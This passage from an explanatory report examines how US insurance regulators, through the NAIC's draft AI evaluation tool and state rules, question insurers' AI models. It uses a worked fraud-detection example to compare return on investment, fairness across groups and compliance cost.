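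Insurers' responses to Exhibit A would answer several questions that the Moody's survey leaves open. The form has separate columns for generalized linear models, for generative models and agents, and for other kinds of AI, so regulators could distinguish an insurer with a thirty-year-old pricing model from one with a chatbot. But states will keep the responses confidential, so outsiders will learn from them only if regulators publish totals.

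A few items in the draft come close to covering returns. The inventory should include each model's financial impact. Insurers also have to discuss any AI with a "material" financial impact and, for systems that affect consumers directly, whether they cut staff when introducing those systems. However, an insurer could answer that a program "lowers claims handling costs" without giving an amount. The draft has no question about what a system cost or what would have happened without it.

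The threshold for "material" is also high, because the amount must be large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. The earlier claim summariser would probably fall well below that threshold, since at best it left an insurer with $1 billion in premium $0.5 million better off.

California will require its insurers to assess how AI, climate risks and cyber threats could affect them financially, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). The aim is to ensure that they can still pay claims years from now, so an AI project that wastes $2 million a year is unlikely to matter much.

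The state is also surveying insurers about their use of AI, with answers due on 30 December. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the survey covers "operational impacts". These could include time or money saved, but California's stated aim is to decide whether consumers need more protection.

### Examining a fraud model

In the earlier fraud example, a model flagged 500 of 10,000 claims for investigation, and investigators proved fraud in 60 of the 500. Suppose the insurer bought the model from a supplier. An examiner working from the NAIC's draft could ask for most of the records below. The last column shows whether the insurer could also use each one to work out its return.

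| Record | What it might contain | Use in measuring the return |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, version and launch date | Sends suspicious car claims to investigators; version 3, live since March 2025 | Shows which claims came before and after the model |
| Data | Claims history, vehicle details, location, and where each came from | Very little, apart from the price of bought data |
| Tests and error rates | Fraud proved in 60 of 500 flagged claims; an estimate of the fraud missed | Useful with the cost of an investigation and the savings per case |
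| Differences between groups | Share of honest customers flagged in each group | None directly |
| Human review | How often investigators clear a flagged claim, and why | Useful if it includes the time they spent |
| Supplier contract | Rights to test the model, notice of updates, fees | Gives part of the cost |
| Monitoring after launch | Monthly error rates, complaints, and what the insurer changed in response | Shows whether the gain lasts |

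The error rates are hard to measure. In the example, 120 of the flagged claims were fraudulent and the model missed another 80, but a real insurer would know only about the 60 it proved. To estimate how many the model missed, the insurer would have to investigate some of the 9,500 unflagged claims. A random sample of 500 would contain about four fraudulent claims and cost $250,000 to investigate. Few insurers are likely to spend that to check a model that brings in $230,000.

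To compare groups, the insurer needs to know which customers belong to each. Insurers usually don't record a customer's race, so they have to estimate it. In a 2023 draft rule on testing life insurers' models, Colorado's regulators proposed estimating race from names and addresses. These estimates are wrong for many individuals but can still reveal a large difference between groups.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC's working group in August that a company should be able to show a case in which a human reviewer challenged the result, changed it or stopped the process. In his view, a written policy that investigators make the final decision isn't enough. Such a case is easy to find for the fraud model, because investigators fail to prove fraud in 440 of the 500 flagged claims. It would be harder to find for a summariser whose output adjusters nearly always accept.

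Imsirovic said that when he asks insurers about governance, they most often say a human is in the loop, but that he had not seen much documentation. This fits Grant Thornton's finding that only 24% of its insurance respondents were very confident they would pass an independent review of their AI controls.

He was similarly sceptical of monitoring that never leads to a change. If the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent falls from 12% to 6%, the examiner will want to know whether anyone adjusted the model or stopped using it. The insurer should also want to know, because at 6% it spends $250,000 on investigations and finds only $240,000 of fraud.

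Imsirovic noted that insurers may struggle to get testing rights and notice of updates into their contracts with model suppliers. If a supplier changes a model without telling the insurer, the insurer's earlier test results and estimate of the return no longer apply to the model it is using.

The largest gap in these records is the baseline from before the insurer had a model. Tests and monitoring describe how the model performs, which could serve as a baseline for version 4, but the draft has no question about how the insurer caught fraud without a model. Suppose adjusters used to refer 100 claims a year to investigators, who proved fraud in 15. That saved 15 × $8,000 − 100 × $500 = $70,000 a year. The model therefore adds only $160,000 of its $230,000, and an insurer could pass the examination without finding this out.

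### Profitable but unfair, or fair but unprofitable

Suppose the fraud model costs $100,000 a year, including testing and monitoring. Its ROI is (160 − 100) / 100 = +60%.

Now suppose that a quarter of the claims come from customers in a minority group. They commit fraud at the same rate as everyone else, 2%, but the model uses location in a way that makes their claims look suspicious. The 380 honest customers it flags are split evenly between the two groups:

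| | Honest customers | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 2,450 | 190 | 7.8% |
| Everyone else | 7,350 | 190 | 2.6% |

An honest customer in the minority group is three times as likely to be investigated and wait longer for payment. The ROI is still +60%, because the insurer doesn't pay for these delays. The insurer would notice them only if enough customers left, complained or sued, as in the lawsuit against State Farm that Cole and colleagues described.

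The insurer could remove location from the model. Suppose the new version still flags 500 claims and treats both groups equally, but investigators prove fraud in 50 cases instead of 60. The net saving falls to 50 × $8,000 − $250,000 = $150,000, which is $80,000 more than before the insurer had a model. The new model would satisfy an examiner better than the old one did, but its ROI would be (80 − 100) / 100 = −20%.

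There may be a version in between that is fair enough and still profitable, but the insurer can find it only by measuring both fairness and profit. For many tools, the two don't conflict. A summariser can treat every customer equally well and still lose money because the time it saves adjusters doesn't reduce costs.

Insurers can also use records of harm to correct an overstated return. Suppose that five of the original model's 60 "fraudsters" were honest customers who dropped their claims because they couldn't face an argument with their insurer. The insurer counted the $40,000 it owed them as a saving. Removing that amount lowers the original model's ROI from +60% to +20%. An insurer that reviews complaints for the regulator could use the same files to check its savings.

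### Insurers' objections

Hilton (2024), in *7 states adopt AI rules; insurer compliance called 'significant lift'*, reported on how much work the bulletin would take. The examination tool met more resistance, and by December 2025 trade groups were heavily criticising it (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). In a letter in NAIC's *Combined Comments*, one commenter called part of the tool very broad and suggested that a separate NAIC group working on privacy might be better placed to handle its questions about data.

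The cost depends mostly on how many models an insurer has and how many states ask for answers. Suppose an insurer with 600 models, about as many as Intact, rates 60 of them as high-risk. Exhibit C alone would require 15 answers for each high-risk model, or 900 in total. At one hour and $100 per answer, that is $90,000, less than 2% of a $5 million AI budget. If 12 states each wanted separate answers, the work would cost about $1.1 million and take six people a year.

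Regulators have mainly tried to reduce the duplication. They can accept answers an insurer has already given to another state if those answers are still current. Pilot states also hold monthly calls to avoid duplicate requests, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. Minutes from NAIC (2026) show that these states planned to focus on insurers based in their own state. After feedback from the pilot, regulators added guidance on when to limit an inquiry, according to the summary of changes in NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

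These replies only partly answer the objection, because every state may still change the questions or add its own. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* also warned that participation in the pilot could be mandatory in some states.

A single law for every state would solve more of the problem. In May 2025 the NAIC asked whether one was needed, and insurers and trade groups urged it to rely on existing law instead, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*. Insurers also object to rules that differ between states, which is slightly at odds with opposing a uniform law. But the NAIC can't force states to adopt a model law unchanged, so insurers could reasonably fear that, say, 30 states would pass 30 different versions.

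The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, asked regulators to leave out algorithms that don't make decisions on their own. The working group refused, replying that such systems still influence decisions, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). The regulators have the better argument. The fraud model never rejects a claim by itself, but it determines which customers face an investigation. Under the insurers' proposal, examiners might have had no reason to look at it.

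Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign of significant enforcement of the bulletin in 2025, but states are now adding their own requirements. On 4 December, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that insurers in the state would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI. Connecticut had already adopted the bulletin and joined the pilot, so an insurer there could soon have three sets of AI requirements to follow and may still not know whether its fraud model saves more money than it costs.
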